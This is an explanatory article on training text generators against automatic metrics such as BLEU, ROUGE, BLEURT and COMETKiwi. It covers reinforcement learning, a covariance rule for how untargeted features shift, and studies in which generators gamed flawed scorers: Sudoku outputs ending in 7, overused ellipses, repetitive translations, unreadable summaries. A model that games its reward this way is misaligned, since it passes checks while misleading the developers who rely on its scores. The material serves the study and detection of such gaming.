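# Optimising text generators against automatic metrics: how the output changes and how to detect it

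## What the metrics measure and how a generator is trained on them

Text generators are computer models that write text in response to an input. They translate sentences, summarise articles, caption pictures and respond to instructions. Their developers need to know how good the text is, but human judgement is slow and expensive. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) estimated that even a simple manual evaluation of summaries, at the scale of one large research competition, would take more than 3,000 hours. Researchers therefore rely on automatic metrics, which are programs that read a text and return a score.

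A developer can use the same score as a training target, adjusting the generator so that its outputs score higher. The score usually rises, but whether the text improves depends on what the metric computes and how training uses the score.

### Generators and references

A generator assigns a probability to every possible output $y$ given an input $x$. Gârbacea and Mei (2020), in *Neural Language Generation*, write this probability as a product over tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

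$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the neural network's adjustable parameters, and each factor is the probability of the next token given the input and the preceding tokens. To produce text, the program samples tokens from these probabilities or searches for a sequence that scores well under them. Ordinary training raises the probability of example texts, token by token. The *base model* is the generator before it is optimised against a metric.

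Most metrics compare an output with a *reference*, a text that counts as a correct output for that input. People usually write the references, but *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained instruction-following models with references from a pool of which people had written 45.2% and other language models had written most of the rest.

The *target metric* is the metric that developers try to raise. A *held-out metric* is one that played no part in training, in selecting data or in decoding (the step at which the generator picks its words). In *MT-R1-Zero*, for example, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained translation models on one of two metrics, BLEU or COMETKiwi, or on their sum. They also scored the results with XCOMET, which they had not used in training.

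### Counting shared words: BLEU, ROUGE-L and CIDEr

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words. BLEU, long the usual metric in machine translation, starts from precision: the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, for $n$ from 1 to 4. Two corrections follow. The first is clipping, under which an n-gram earns credit no more often than it occurs in the reference. Take the reference "the committee postponed the vote on Monday". An output consisting of "the" seven times would have a single-word precision of 7/7 without clipping, and has 2/7 with it. The second correction is a brevity penalty, BP, because precision alone would favour very short outputs. With equal weights on the four precisions $p_n$, the formula is

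$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\Big), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ that of the reference. The exponential of the averaged logarithms is the geometric mean of the four precisions. Where there are several references, each n-gram's limit comes from whichever reference contains it most often, and $r$ is the length of the closest one.

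BLEU can score a false output above an accurate one, as two outputs for the committee sentence show. Both are as long as the reference, so BP is 1. The first, "on Monday the committee postponed the vote", reorders the reference without changing its meaning. All seven words match, but no n-gram containing "Monday the" appears in the reference, so the precisions are 7/7, 5/6, 3/5 and 2/4, and BLEU is 0.71. The second, "the committee postponed the vote on Tuesday", is false. Its one wrong word comes last, so it spoils only one n-gram of each length. The precisions are 6/7, 5/6, 4/5 and 3/4, and BLEU is 0.81.

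The position of an error affects BLEU as much as the number of errors. Replacing "postponed" with "delayed" in the middle of the sentence breaks two word pairs, three triples and three of the four four-word sequences. BLEU falls to 0.49, although most readers would accept the result as a fair paraphrase.

BLEU's designers meant it to score whole test sets, adding up the matches across all the sentences. Training needs a score for each output, and a single sentence that shares no four-word sequence with the reference would get zero, however good it is. Chang and colleagues apply smoothing, which keeps the precisions of the longer n-grams above zero when nothing matches.

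ROUGE-L, from Lin's package for summaries, drops the requirement that matching words be adjacent. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. Dividing its length by that of the reference gives recall $R$; dividing by that of the output gives precision $P$. The score combines them:

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

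A large $\beta$ makes the score almost pure recall, and Lin used it that way in the competitions; $\beta = 1$ weighs the two equally. Lin's own illustration takes "police killed the gunman" as the reference. "Police kill the gunman" gets 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" 0.5, whereas counting shared word pairs cannot separate the two. That is a real gain. It does not rescue the committee sentence, as these scores (with $\beta = 1$) show:

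| Output | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| the committee postponed the vote on Monday | 1.00 | 1.00 | identical |
| the committee postponed the vote on Tuesday | 0.81 | 0.86 | wrong day |
| on Monday the committee postponed the vote | 0.71 | 0.71 | same meaning |
| the committee postponed the vote | 0.67 | 0.83 | day missing |
| the committee delayed the vote on Monday | 0.49 | 0.86 | nearly the same meaning |
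| the committee cancelled the vote on Monday | 0.49 | 0.86 | wrong event |

Neither metric scores the faithful sentences higher than the unfaithful ones. "Delayed" and "cancelled" get identical scores because both metrics check only whether the word is "postponed".

CIDEr is the usual n-gram metric for image captions. *CIDEr* (2014) defines it as the average cosine similarity between the output's n-gram counts and those of each reference, with more weight on n-grams that are rare across the dataset. A variant, CIDEr-D, adds clipping and a penalty on length differences. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), which adopted the variant for a public evaluation server, says the changes were meant to make the metric harder to game.

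### Comparing vectors and predicting human ratings

The trouble with synonyms led to metrics that compare numerical representations of words. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, start from the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". Their metric passes each text through BERT, a pretrained language model, which turns every token into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. It then computes the cosine similarity between each token in one text and each token in the other, and matches greedily: every token takes its most similar counterpart, even if another token has already taken the same one. With reference tokens $x_i$, output tokens $\hat{x}_j$ and vectors scaled to length one,

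$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i} \max_{j}\, \mathbf{x}_i^\top \hat{\mathbf{x}}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_{j} \max_{i}\, \mathbf{x}_i^\top \hat{\mathbf{x}}_j, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

BERTScore is an *embedding metric*. It measures similarity using the representations BERT learned by predicting missing words, with an optional weighting that gives rare words more influence. The calculation uses no human ratings.

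*Learned metrics* fit a network to human judgements. In *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) feed the reference and the output into BERT together, add one linear layer on top, and train the whole network to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and a human rating. Rated examples are scarce, often a few thousand, so they first train on about 6.5 million sentence pairs made by artificially altering Wikipedia text. In that first stage, the network learns to predict each pair's BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, among other values, so BLEURT is not a fully independent check on the metrics it was meant to replace.

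COMET, a metric for translation, also uses the source text. In its Estimator version (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020, *COMET*), a multilingual encoder turns the source, output and reference into one vector each. The program multiplies the output's vector element by element with each of the other two, and also takes the absolute differences. A small network then predicts a human score from the results. On English–German data from 2019, a version trained on error annotations ordered about 70% of translation pairs the same way as human raters, against about 62% for BLEU. The benchmark leaves out pairs with close human scores, which are harder to order.

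*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the two most common kinds of rating. In direct assessment, mostly non-expert raters score a translation from 0 to 100. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error, and the translation generally loses one point for a minor error and five for a major one. A metric trained on such ratings learns the raters' habits as well as their judgement.

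*Quality estimation* scores a translation without a reference. *CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) joins the translation and its source into one sequence, encodes it, and passes the vector of the first position to a two-layer network that outputs the score. An early training stage used references, but the finished metric does not need them. The system won a 2022 competition with a rank correlation of 0.572 with human scores, which is useful but far from perfect. Its successor, described in *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (2023), kept the architecture, added data and larger encoders, and gained up to ten correlation points. Feng and colleagues used the 2023 version as their reward. With such a metric, developers can train a generator on any source text without needing a translator. The drawback is that the metric's network alone determines whether the score reflects a correct translation.

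MetricX-25 is a single model that can score a translation with or without a reference. Juraska and colleagues add synthetic bad translations to its training data, including fluent sentences unrelated to the source, because ordinary rated data contain too few of them. On three language pairs, MetricX-25 with references agreed with human raters on the ordering of individual translations (ties included) in 55% to 69% of comparisons. When it ranked whole translation systems by their average scores, agreement on a related measure was 77% to 92%. Averaging cancels many of the errors in individual scores, so a training algorithm that scores one output at a time gets a less reliable signal than these system rankings suggest.

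### Turning the score into a training signal

Likelihood training shows the generator a text to imitate. Reinforcement learning lets the generator write its own texts and then adjusts their probabilities by their scores. With the metric as the reward $R(x,y)$, the aim is to maximise the expected score of what the generator writes:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

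BLEU is built from counts and has no useful slope to follow, but the policy gradient, the standard way to climb this objective, needs none:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Moving the parameters along $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ makes output $y$ more probable. Training moves them in this direction if $y$ scores above the baseline $b$, and in the opposite direction if it scores below. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on $y$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all outputs always sum to one. A well-chosen baseline also reduces noise in the gradient estimate.

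Both Feng and colleagues and Chang and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from 2024 that takes its baseline from the generator's own attempts. For each input it samples a group of $G$ outputs, scores them as $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and gives each an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

It then maximises, on average over inputs and sampled groups,

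$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{base}})$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the output's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. The clip removes the incentive to push this ratio further once it has moved by more than $\varepsilon$ in the rewarded direction. The KL divergence in the last term measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the base model. Its weight, $\beta$, is unrelated to the $\beta$ in ROUGE-L. Feng and colleagues sampled eight outputs per input, set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 and set $\beta$ to zero, so their objective did not penalise the model for moving away from the base model.

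Suppose a group consists of three outputs from the table: the Tuesday sentence (0.81), the reordered Monday sentence (0.71) and the "delayed" paraphrase (0.49). The mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation 0.13, which gives advantages of about +1.05, +0.29 and −1.34. The update pushes up the probability of the false Tuesday sentence most strongly and pushes down the probability of the faithful "delayed" paraphrase. Because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, scores of 0.81 and 0.80 in a group of two produce advantages of +1 and −1, exactly as 0.81 and 0.10 would. A difference within the metric's margin of error can therefore affect the update as much as a real one.

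The reward often includes more than the metric score. Feng and colleagues ask the model to reason before it translates. They give −3 to any response that breaks the required layout and 1 plus the metric score to a well-formed one. Chang and colleagues use plain BLEU as the reward and train on the 5,000 prompts where the base model's BLEU was lowest. BLEU appeals to them partly because computing it can be up to 48 times faster than running the 8-billion-parameter reward model (a network trained on human preferences) that they compare it with.

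A developer can also apply a metric without changing the generator. *Best-of-n* samples $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. *Minimum Bayes risk decoding* samples many outputs and keeps the one with the highest average similarity to the others, as measured by a metric. In both methods, as in reinforcement learning, the metric determines which of the generator's possible texts a reader gets.

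### What a higher score can mean

Three changes to the committee sentence would all look like progress on a chart of BLEU.

In the first, the base model writes "the committee cancelled the vote on Monday" and the trained model writes "on Monday the committee postponed the vote". BLEU rises from 0.49 to 0.71, and the text is better because "postponed" replaces the incorrect "cancelled".

In the second, the base model already writes the reordered sentence, and the trained model learns to put the day last, as the reference does. This raises BLEU from 0.71 to 1.00. The facts stay the same and only the *surface form* changes. Surface form means a text's words, word order, syntax, length, punctuation and layout, as distinct from its content. Such a change is often harmless, but a uniform shift across thousands of outputs could matter to someone who cares about style or variety.

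In the third, the trained model replaces the reordered sentence with the one about Tuesday. This raises BLEU from 0.71 to 0.81 but makes the text worse.

The second and third cases are both *metric overfitting*, a rise in the target metric without a matching rise in the quality it stands for. They call for different responses, since a developer may accept a new word order, but wrong dates are a reason to withdraw the model. The size of the gain does not show which response is needed, because the largest of the three gains came from the change that left the meaning intact and the smallest from the one that did damage. A test-set average makes the cases harder to distinguish, because one training run can correct some outputs, rephrase others and corrupt a few, and still raise the average. Checks on an optimised generator therefore need evidence beyond the target metric to tell these cases apart.

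## Why raising a score changes properties it does not measure

A metric scores a whole text, and training raises or lowers the probability of that whole text. Other features of high-scoring texts therefore become more common along with the words that raised the score. If passive sentences happen to score better than active ones, training produces more passives, even though the metric has no rule about grammar.

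### The covariance rule

Take one input, and an objective that combines the expected reward with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$:

$$\sum_y p(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{base}})$$

The distribution that maximises it is the base distribution reweighted by an exponential of the reward:

$$p_\lambda(y) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\lambda R(y)}}{Z(\lambda)}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}, \qquad Z(\lambda) = \sum_y p_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\lambda R(y)}$$

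The distribution $p_\lambda$ maximises the objective because the objective equals $\frac{1}{\lambda}\big(\log Z(\lambda) - D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_\lambda)\big)$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $p$ is $p_\lambda$. Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the optimisation. At $\lambda = 0$ the formula gives the base model, and as $\lambda$ grows, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs. When $\beta$ is zero, as in Feng and colleagues' translation runs, no finite $\lambda$ applies, and only the length and details of training limit how far the model moves from the base model.

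Now let $f(y)$ be any measurable feature of a text, such as its number of words, or a value of 1 for a passive sentence and 0 for an active one. Differentiating the logarithm of $p_\lambda(y)$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\log p_\lambda(y) = R(y) - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[R]$$

so an output gains probability exactly when it scores above the current average. Multiplying by $p_\lambda(y)\,f(y)$ and summing over all outputs gives the rate at which the feature's average changes:

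$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[f] = \mathbb{E}_\lambda\big[f\,(R - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[R])\big] = \text{Cov}_\lambda(f, R)$$

As optimisation gets stronger, the average of a feature $f$ changes at a rate equal to the covariance of $f$ with the reward. If $f$ is the reward itself, this covariance is its variance, which is never negative, so under this formula stronger optimisation cannot lower the average reward. Other features can have positive or negative covariance with the reward, so their averages can rise or fall.

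With many inputs, the change in a property depends on its covariance with the score among outputs for the same input, averaged over inputs. Training moves probability only between translations of the same sentence, so if short source sentences get both short translations and high scores, that association does not make translations shorter.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference is "the vote was postponed until Monday" and the base model chooses among four outputs. The rewards are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

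| Output | Voice | Base probability | Reward | Probability at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the committee put off the vote | active | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| the vote was postponed by the committee | passive | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| the committee postponed the vote | active | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.14 |
| the vote was postponed | passive | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.32 |

The mean reward rises from 0.42 to 0.52, while the share of passive sentences rises from 40% to 68%. Readers would notice that most sentences are now passive, but a developer watching only the score would see just a moderate gain.

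For a yes-or-no feature with share $q$, the covariance has a simple form:

$$\text{Cov}(f,R) = q\,(1-q)\,\big(\bar R_{\text{with}} - \bar R_{\text{without}}\big)$$

Under the base model, passives score 0.55 on average and actives 0.33, so the covariance between score and passive voice is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.217, or 0.052. If the passive share kept rising at that rate until $\lambda = 5$, it would reach 66%, which is close to the true figure.

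Linear extrapolation can also mislead, because the covariance changes as the distribution changes. Only one output in the table contains the word "by". Its reward of 0.5 is above the average at first, so its share rises from 30% to about 36% near $\lambda = 4$. Once the average passes 0.5, its share falls, reaching 5% at $\lambda = 20$. A feature that becomes more common early in training may therefore be rare by the end.

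The passives here score higher because the reference happens to be passive. They would spread just as fast if they merely tended to appear in outputs that scored well for some other reason, because the calculation does not require the passive voice to cause the higher scores.

### From the formula to real training

Real training only approximates the exponential formula. It stops after a limited number of steps, learns from a handful of samples per input, and adjusts parameters that all inputs share. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a relation that holds for any update. Let $\omega(y)$ be an output's probability after the update divided by its probability before. For a feature of the text,

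$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[f] = \text{Cov}(\omega, f)$$

because averaging $f$ under the new probabilities is the same as averaging $\omega f$ under the old ones, and $\omega$ itself averages to one. This is a form of the Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. The full equation has a second term for traits that change within the individual. That term matters for measurements taken inside the neural network, whose internal representations can shift during training. It is zero for features of the text, since a passive sentence stays passive whichever version of the model wrote it.

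If an update multiplies each probability by the exponential of a small multiple of the reward, $\omega$ is roughly one plus a constant times $R - \mathbb{E}[R]$, and the result reduces to the covariance rule for the reward. A developer can use that rule to forecast a shift from the base model's scored outputs, assuming that the reward drives the reweighting. After the update, the covariance with $\omega$ accounts for the shift whatever caused it.

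Soubki and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Most training conditions added a hint to the prompt, such as "Another person suggested D", but the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. They varied how often the hints were correct, trained for 100 updates, and then measured how strongly wrong hints pushed the model towards wrong answers.

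Models whose training hints were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. The final effect of hints was near zero in models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints. This fits the covariance rule, because with four options a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so following it would bring no extra reward. Summed over training, the covariance with $\omega$ was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition, on a scale where 1 means the model always follows the hint.

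In another of their experiments, a feature's correlation with the reward in the base model predicted the direction of its shift much more reliably than the size. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. They first froze the layers that produced these features, which kept the second term of the Price equation at zero. Features generally rose if they had correlated positively with the reward before training and fell if they had correlated negatively. All of them levelled off after about three to five of the 20 updates, while accuracy on the training problems kept improving.

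*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses the same problem with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for misaligned behaviour, developed it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. In the terms used here, a feature's covariance with the reward measures one such pressure. The team verified the framework empirically across several training pipelines. It is mainly interested in misaligned traits, and considers the existing arguments about them mostly qualitative. Knowing which pressure favours a trait would let developers act on the cause.

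### How unwanted features come to score well

The covariance rule takes the rewards as given, so it does not explain why an unwanted feature would correlate with high scores. For metrics trained on human ratings, *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies three causes in the rated data: errors in the ratings, accidental associations among correct ratings, and kinds of text that the ratings do not cover.

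Rating errors produce a problem called noise-induced spurious correlation. One study of it used Sudoku because an answer is definitely right or wrong. The generator receives the first part of a completed 9-by-9 grid as a row of numbers and writes the rest. A neural classifier estimates the probability that the result is a valid grid, and that estimate is the reward.

The researchers trained the classifier on a million labelled grids, including 500 invalid grids that they had deliberately labelled "valid". Those 500 grids all ended in the number 7, and no others did. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on test data of the same kind, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers gave it. Ordinary likelihood training on the grids labelled valid had produced a generator that completed 74.7% of grids correctly. Under reinforcement learning, the average reward rose above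 0.8 and about 85% of the outputs ended in 7, but fewer than 15% were valid at any point in training.

The covariance rule shows how a scoring error that affects only rare outputs can come to affect most of them. If one output in a thousand has some feature, and all such outputs score 0.8 higher than the rest, reweighting multiplies the odds of the feature by $e^{0.8\lambda}$. The feature then appears in about 5% of outputs at $\lambda = 5$ and about 75% at $\lambda = 10$. Growth is slow while the feature is rare and fast once it is common, so a small sample taken early in training could easily miss it. Test accuracy offers little protection, because it weights each kind of text by how often it occurs in the rated data, and training changes how often each kind occurs in the output.

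Correct ratings can also mislead, a problem Pang and colleagues call naturally occurring spurious correlation. They trained a scorer to rate Chinese-to-English translations token by token, using translations in which experts had marked the errors. An ellipsis ("...") is rarely the mistake in a sentence, and the experts had found nothing wrong with 98.3% of them, so the scorer gave ellipses nearly full marks. Although a KL penalty was applied throughout reinforcement learning, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters. The reward rose too, but BLEU, which was not the target, never exceeded 21.0 in any run, compared with 23.1 for the base model.

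The overused token differed between runs. One translation model overused "conduct", writing that "the 66 countries and regions have been able to conduct the evidence" where the reference reports evidence of Zika transmission in 66 countries. Another overused "in accordance with". Banning ellipses after the first run would not have prevented either problem.

A second Sudoku experiment shows that such an association can go unnoticed when test accuracy is high. Here the labels were correct, but 99.9% of the invalid grids in the data had a repeated number among their last nine. The classifier could therefore do well by checking for repeats, and it reached 99.9% accuracy. In the first 1,500 steps of training, the generator mostly wrote endings without repeats, but 92.8% of these outputs were invalid. The invalid ones still received an average reward of 0.983, compared with 0.999 for the valid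 ones.

The remaining cause is covariate shift. During training, the generator starts to write kinds of text that barely appear in the rated data, so the metric's scores for them are unreliable. In one case, researchers rewarded a summariser using a classifier that judged whether a summary was faithful to its source articles. The shortest summary in the classifier's data had seven tokens. After training, more than 90% of the summariser's outputs had two tokens or fewer, which made them hard to call unfaithful but useless as summaries.

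They found a subtler case with BLEURT, the learned metric of Sellam and colleagues. Reinforcement learning on German–English translation raised the BLEURT score from 63.9 to 65.5, but translations of source texts longer than 180 tokens became more and more repetitive. Of the 247,157 rated translations used to train BLEURT, only 58 had repeats in more than 40% of their three-token sequences, so the metric was trained on almost no examples of heavy repetition and did not penalise it. Among translations of the long texts, the highly repetitive ones averaged 42.7 and those with little repetition averaged 42.3.

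These experiments were designed to show that the failures can happen, and they did. They provide little evidence of how often the failures happen, because the models were small and, in the Sudoku experiments, the researchers generally chose the KL weight that gave the highest reward, which favours models that exploit the classifier's mistakes.

The BLEURT case is also hard to explain by covariance, because a difference of 0.4 points favours repetition only weakly. The averages mix different source texts, so the difference between translations of the same text may have been larger. It is also possible that BLEURT barely rewarded or penalised repetition, and that repetition grew for reasons unrelated to the score.

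### Shifts that do not depend on what the metric measures

Reinforcement learning can change a generator even when the reward carries no information. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) studied REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. They expected it to concentrate probability on tokens that were already likely, which they call the peakiness effect, because the model samples those tokens more often.

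If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, and both earn a reward of 1 against a baseline of zero, the average update to the model's parameters is zero because the reward does not distinguish between them. Individual updates are not zero, however. On average, four out of five widen the likelier token's lead, and one in five narrows it by four times as much, measured in log-odds. Any particular sentence opening comes up only a few times in a training run, so after most openings the likelier token gains probability and the less frequent correction never happens.

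Choshen and colleagues tested this with 10,000 next-token distributions from a translation model with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens. They gave every token the same reward and updated each distribution once. The average entropy, which measures how widely probability is spread, fell from 2.9 to 2.85. GRPO avoids this exact case because equal scores give advantages of zero, but it still updates on noise.

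They then made the reward informative, giving 2 points for the correct token, 1 for each of the ten tokens that were most likely at the start, and 0 for the rest. Entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001 within 100,000 steps, so the model had become almost deterministic. But in that time the correct token became the model's top choice only if it had started in second place. When it started below fourth place, its probability barely rose even after a million steps.

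The same concentration appeared in a real German–English system trained on expected BLEU. Average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82, and BLEU rose slightly, from 30.31 to 30.73. When the base model's first choice differed from the reference token, the reference token was outside its top three about half the time, and the simulations suggest that training would rarely have promoted it. The researchers suspected that much of the gain came from the sharper distribution and had little to do with what BLEU rewards.

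Sharpening by itself changes the features of the text. Squaring the four base probabilities in the worked example and rescaling them to sum to one lowers the passive share from 40% to 33%. It also lowers the mean reward from 0.42 to 0.39, because the most likely output has the worst score. In a good translation model, the most likely outputs tend to be among the better ones, so sharpening could raise BLEU even if the model has learned nothing from the metric.

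Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether a more peaked output distribution accounts for the gains in BLEU. They varied the temperature, a setting that makes the distribution flatter or more peaked, and compared how peaked it became with the change in BLEU. The gains did not depend on how peaked the distribution was, whether the training text came from the model's original domain or a new one. For instance, rescaling the rewards improved BLEU without making the distribution any more peaked than plain policy gradient did. A more peaked distribution therefore cannot fully explain the higher BLEU, and the model does learn something from the reward.

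Their results still confirm the side effect. Every variant of policy gradient they tried generally made the distribution more peaked, though less so at higher temperatures. A developer who finds less varied wording after training on BLEU therefore cannot attribute the change to BLEU without a control run in which the reward carries no information.

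## What happens when the reward is n-gram overlap

Training a generator on BLEU, ROUGE or CIDEr usually raises that score, but the effect on the quality of the text has varied widely. The output of translation and summarisation systems built between 2016 and 2019 read no better after such training, and in some cases much worse. In two later studies, from 2023 and 2025, which started from stronger language models, quality rose along with the score.

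### Translation: higher BLEU, same human rating

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, describe the neural network that Google built to improve on its older phrase-based translator. They trained it by likelihood until it stopped improving and then continued with reinforcement learning, which took about three days for English–French. A small likelihood term stayed in the objective. The reward was GLEU, a variant of BLEU for single sentences. It pools all runs of one to four words and takes the lower of precision and recall:

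$$\text{GLEU} = \min\left(\frac{m}{n_{\text{output}}},\; \frac{m}{n_{\text{reference}}}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of matching n-grams, and the denominators are the total numbers of n-grams in the output and the reference. A sentence with no four-word match can still score above zero. In the committee example, however, GLEU ranks the outputs in the same order as BLEU, with 0.82 for the false Tuesday sentence, 0.77 for the faithful reordered one and 0.59 for the "delayed" paraphrase.

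Reinforcement learning raised English–French BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92, averaged over eight models. On English–German, it raised BLEU by about 0.4 points on the development set, which the researchers used to decide when to stop training, but BLEU on the test set fell from 24.67 to 24.60.

The human test used a system that combined the eight English–French models. Its BLEU was 40.35 before reinforcement learning and 41.16 after. Raters fluent in both languages scored translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6. The system's average score was 4.46 before reinforcement learning and 4.44 after. Translations by the phrase-based system averaged 3.87, and human translations averaged 4.82.

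Wu and colleagues offer three possible explanations: 500 sentences may be too few, a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too small for raters to notice, or BLEU may not match what raters value. In their results, moving from the phrase-based system to the neural one added 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points. At that rate, another 0.81 BLEU should have raised the rating by roughly 0.14, but the rating did not rise. Without error margins, it is impossible to tell whether 500 sentences were enough to detect a gain of that size. The experiment therefore found neither benefit nor harm to readers. The researchers left reinforcement learning out of their later tests on Google's production data.

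According to Wu and colleagues, the training did usefully teach the model to translate the whole sentence, because omissions and additions lower the reward. They offer this to explain why the model gained little from tuning two settings in the search procedure, one that corrects a bias towards short outputs and one that penalises leaving source words untranslated. Tuning them raised development-set BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4 for the likelihood-trained model, but only from 32.0 to 32.2 for the reinforced one. Some of the gain from reinforcement learning could therefore be achieved more easily by tuning the search.

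BLEU did not disappear as a reward for translation: Feng and colleagues still used it in 2025, alongside COMETKiwi.

### Summarisation: more shared words, less readable text

Most summarisation research of this period used the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, about 300,000 news articles and the bullet-point highlights that the outlets published with them. Each article has a single reference. Besides ROUGE-L, researchers usually reported ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, which count shared single words and shared word pairs.

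Paulus, Xiong and Socher (*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, 2017) trained one summariser in three ways: by likelihood, by reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L, and by a mixture of the two. For 100 articles, five crowd workers then rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance, without knowing which model had written it.

Training on ROUGE-L alone gave the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and the least readable summaries. Training on a mixture of ROUGE-L and likelihood got the best human ratings on both questions and still beat likelihood training alone on ROUGE. The mixture's ROUGE-L was 36.90, against 39.08 for the ROUGE-only model, while ROUGE-2 was almost the same for both (15.82 and 15.75). Because ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, a model can raise it without reproducing more of the reference's phrases. A likelihood term with a weight of only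 0.0016, against 0.9984 for the reinforcement term, was enough to keep the mixture's summaries readable.

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, found a larger drop in readability with a different summariser. They started from a likelihood-trained baseline, trained it further with several rewards, and had three English speakers rate the summaries of 50 articles. They also ran a test in which a program blanks out a name in a sentence and a question-answering model predicts the name from the summary. The model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the correct answer.

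| Model | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-2 | Answer confidence | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 37.44 | 17.78 | 40.12 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| Reward: ROUGE-L | 41.60 | 16.30 | 37.90 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Reward: ROUGE-L and question answering, equal weights | 38.33 | 18.06 | 41.01 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Reward: the same, weights fitted to human ratings | 37.94 | 17.81 | 41.39 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Human reference | – | – | – | 7.27 | 7.40 |

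Training with ROUGE-L as the reward raised ROUGE-L by more than four points and lowered readability by almost five. Summaries often began sensibly but drifted into meaningless text as they grew longer. Relevance fell much less, so raters could still recognise the article's content in text they found very hard to read. Two automatic scores, ROUGE-2 and answer confidence, also fell, which was a warning sign.

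All the models trained with reinforcement learning kept a likelihood term, so including one does not guarantee readable text. Summaries were a full point more readable when the reward used fitted weights, which gave ROUGE-L a smaller share, than when it used equal weights. Scialom and colleagues suspect that the heavier weight on ROUGE-L caused the difference.

ROUGE had a good record at ranking whole summarisation systems, but reinforcement learning needs it to rank individual summaries of the same article. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 2,500 human-rated summaries, five for each of 500 news articles. Rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.29 for ROUGE-1, 0.26 for ROUGE-2 and 0.27 for ROUGE-L. BLEU reached 0.31, as did a comparison of BERT vectors.

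They also defined a good summary as one that had an average rating of at least 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, and ranked in the top two for its article. Only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-L identified as good met that standard. Training against ROUGE-L will therefore often reinforce mediocre summaries.

### When ROUGE controls only part of the system

Some systems trained on ROUGE did produce summaries that readers liked. Chen and Bansal (2018), in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, asked crowd workers to compare 100 of their system's summaries with those of an earlier, likelihood-trained system. The workers judged the new system better on relevance and readability.

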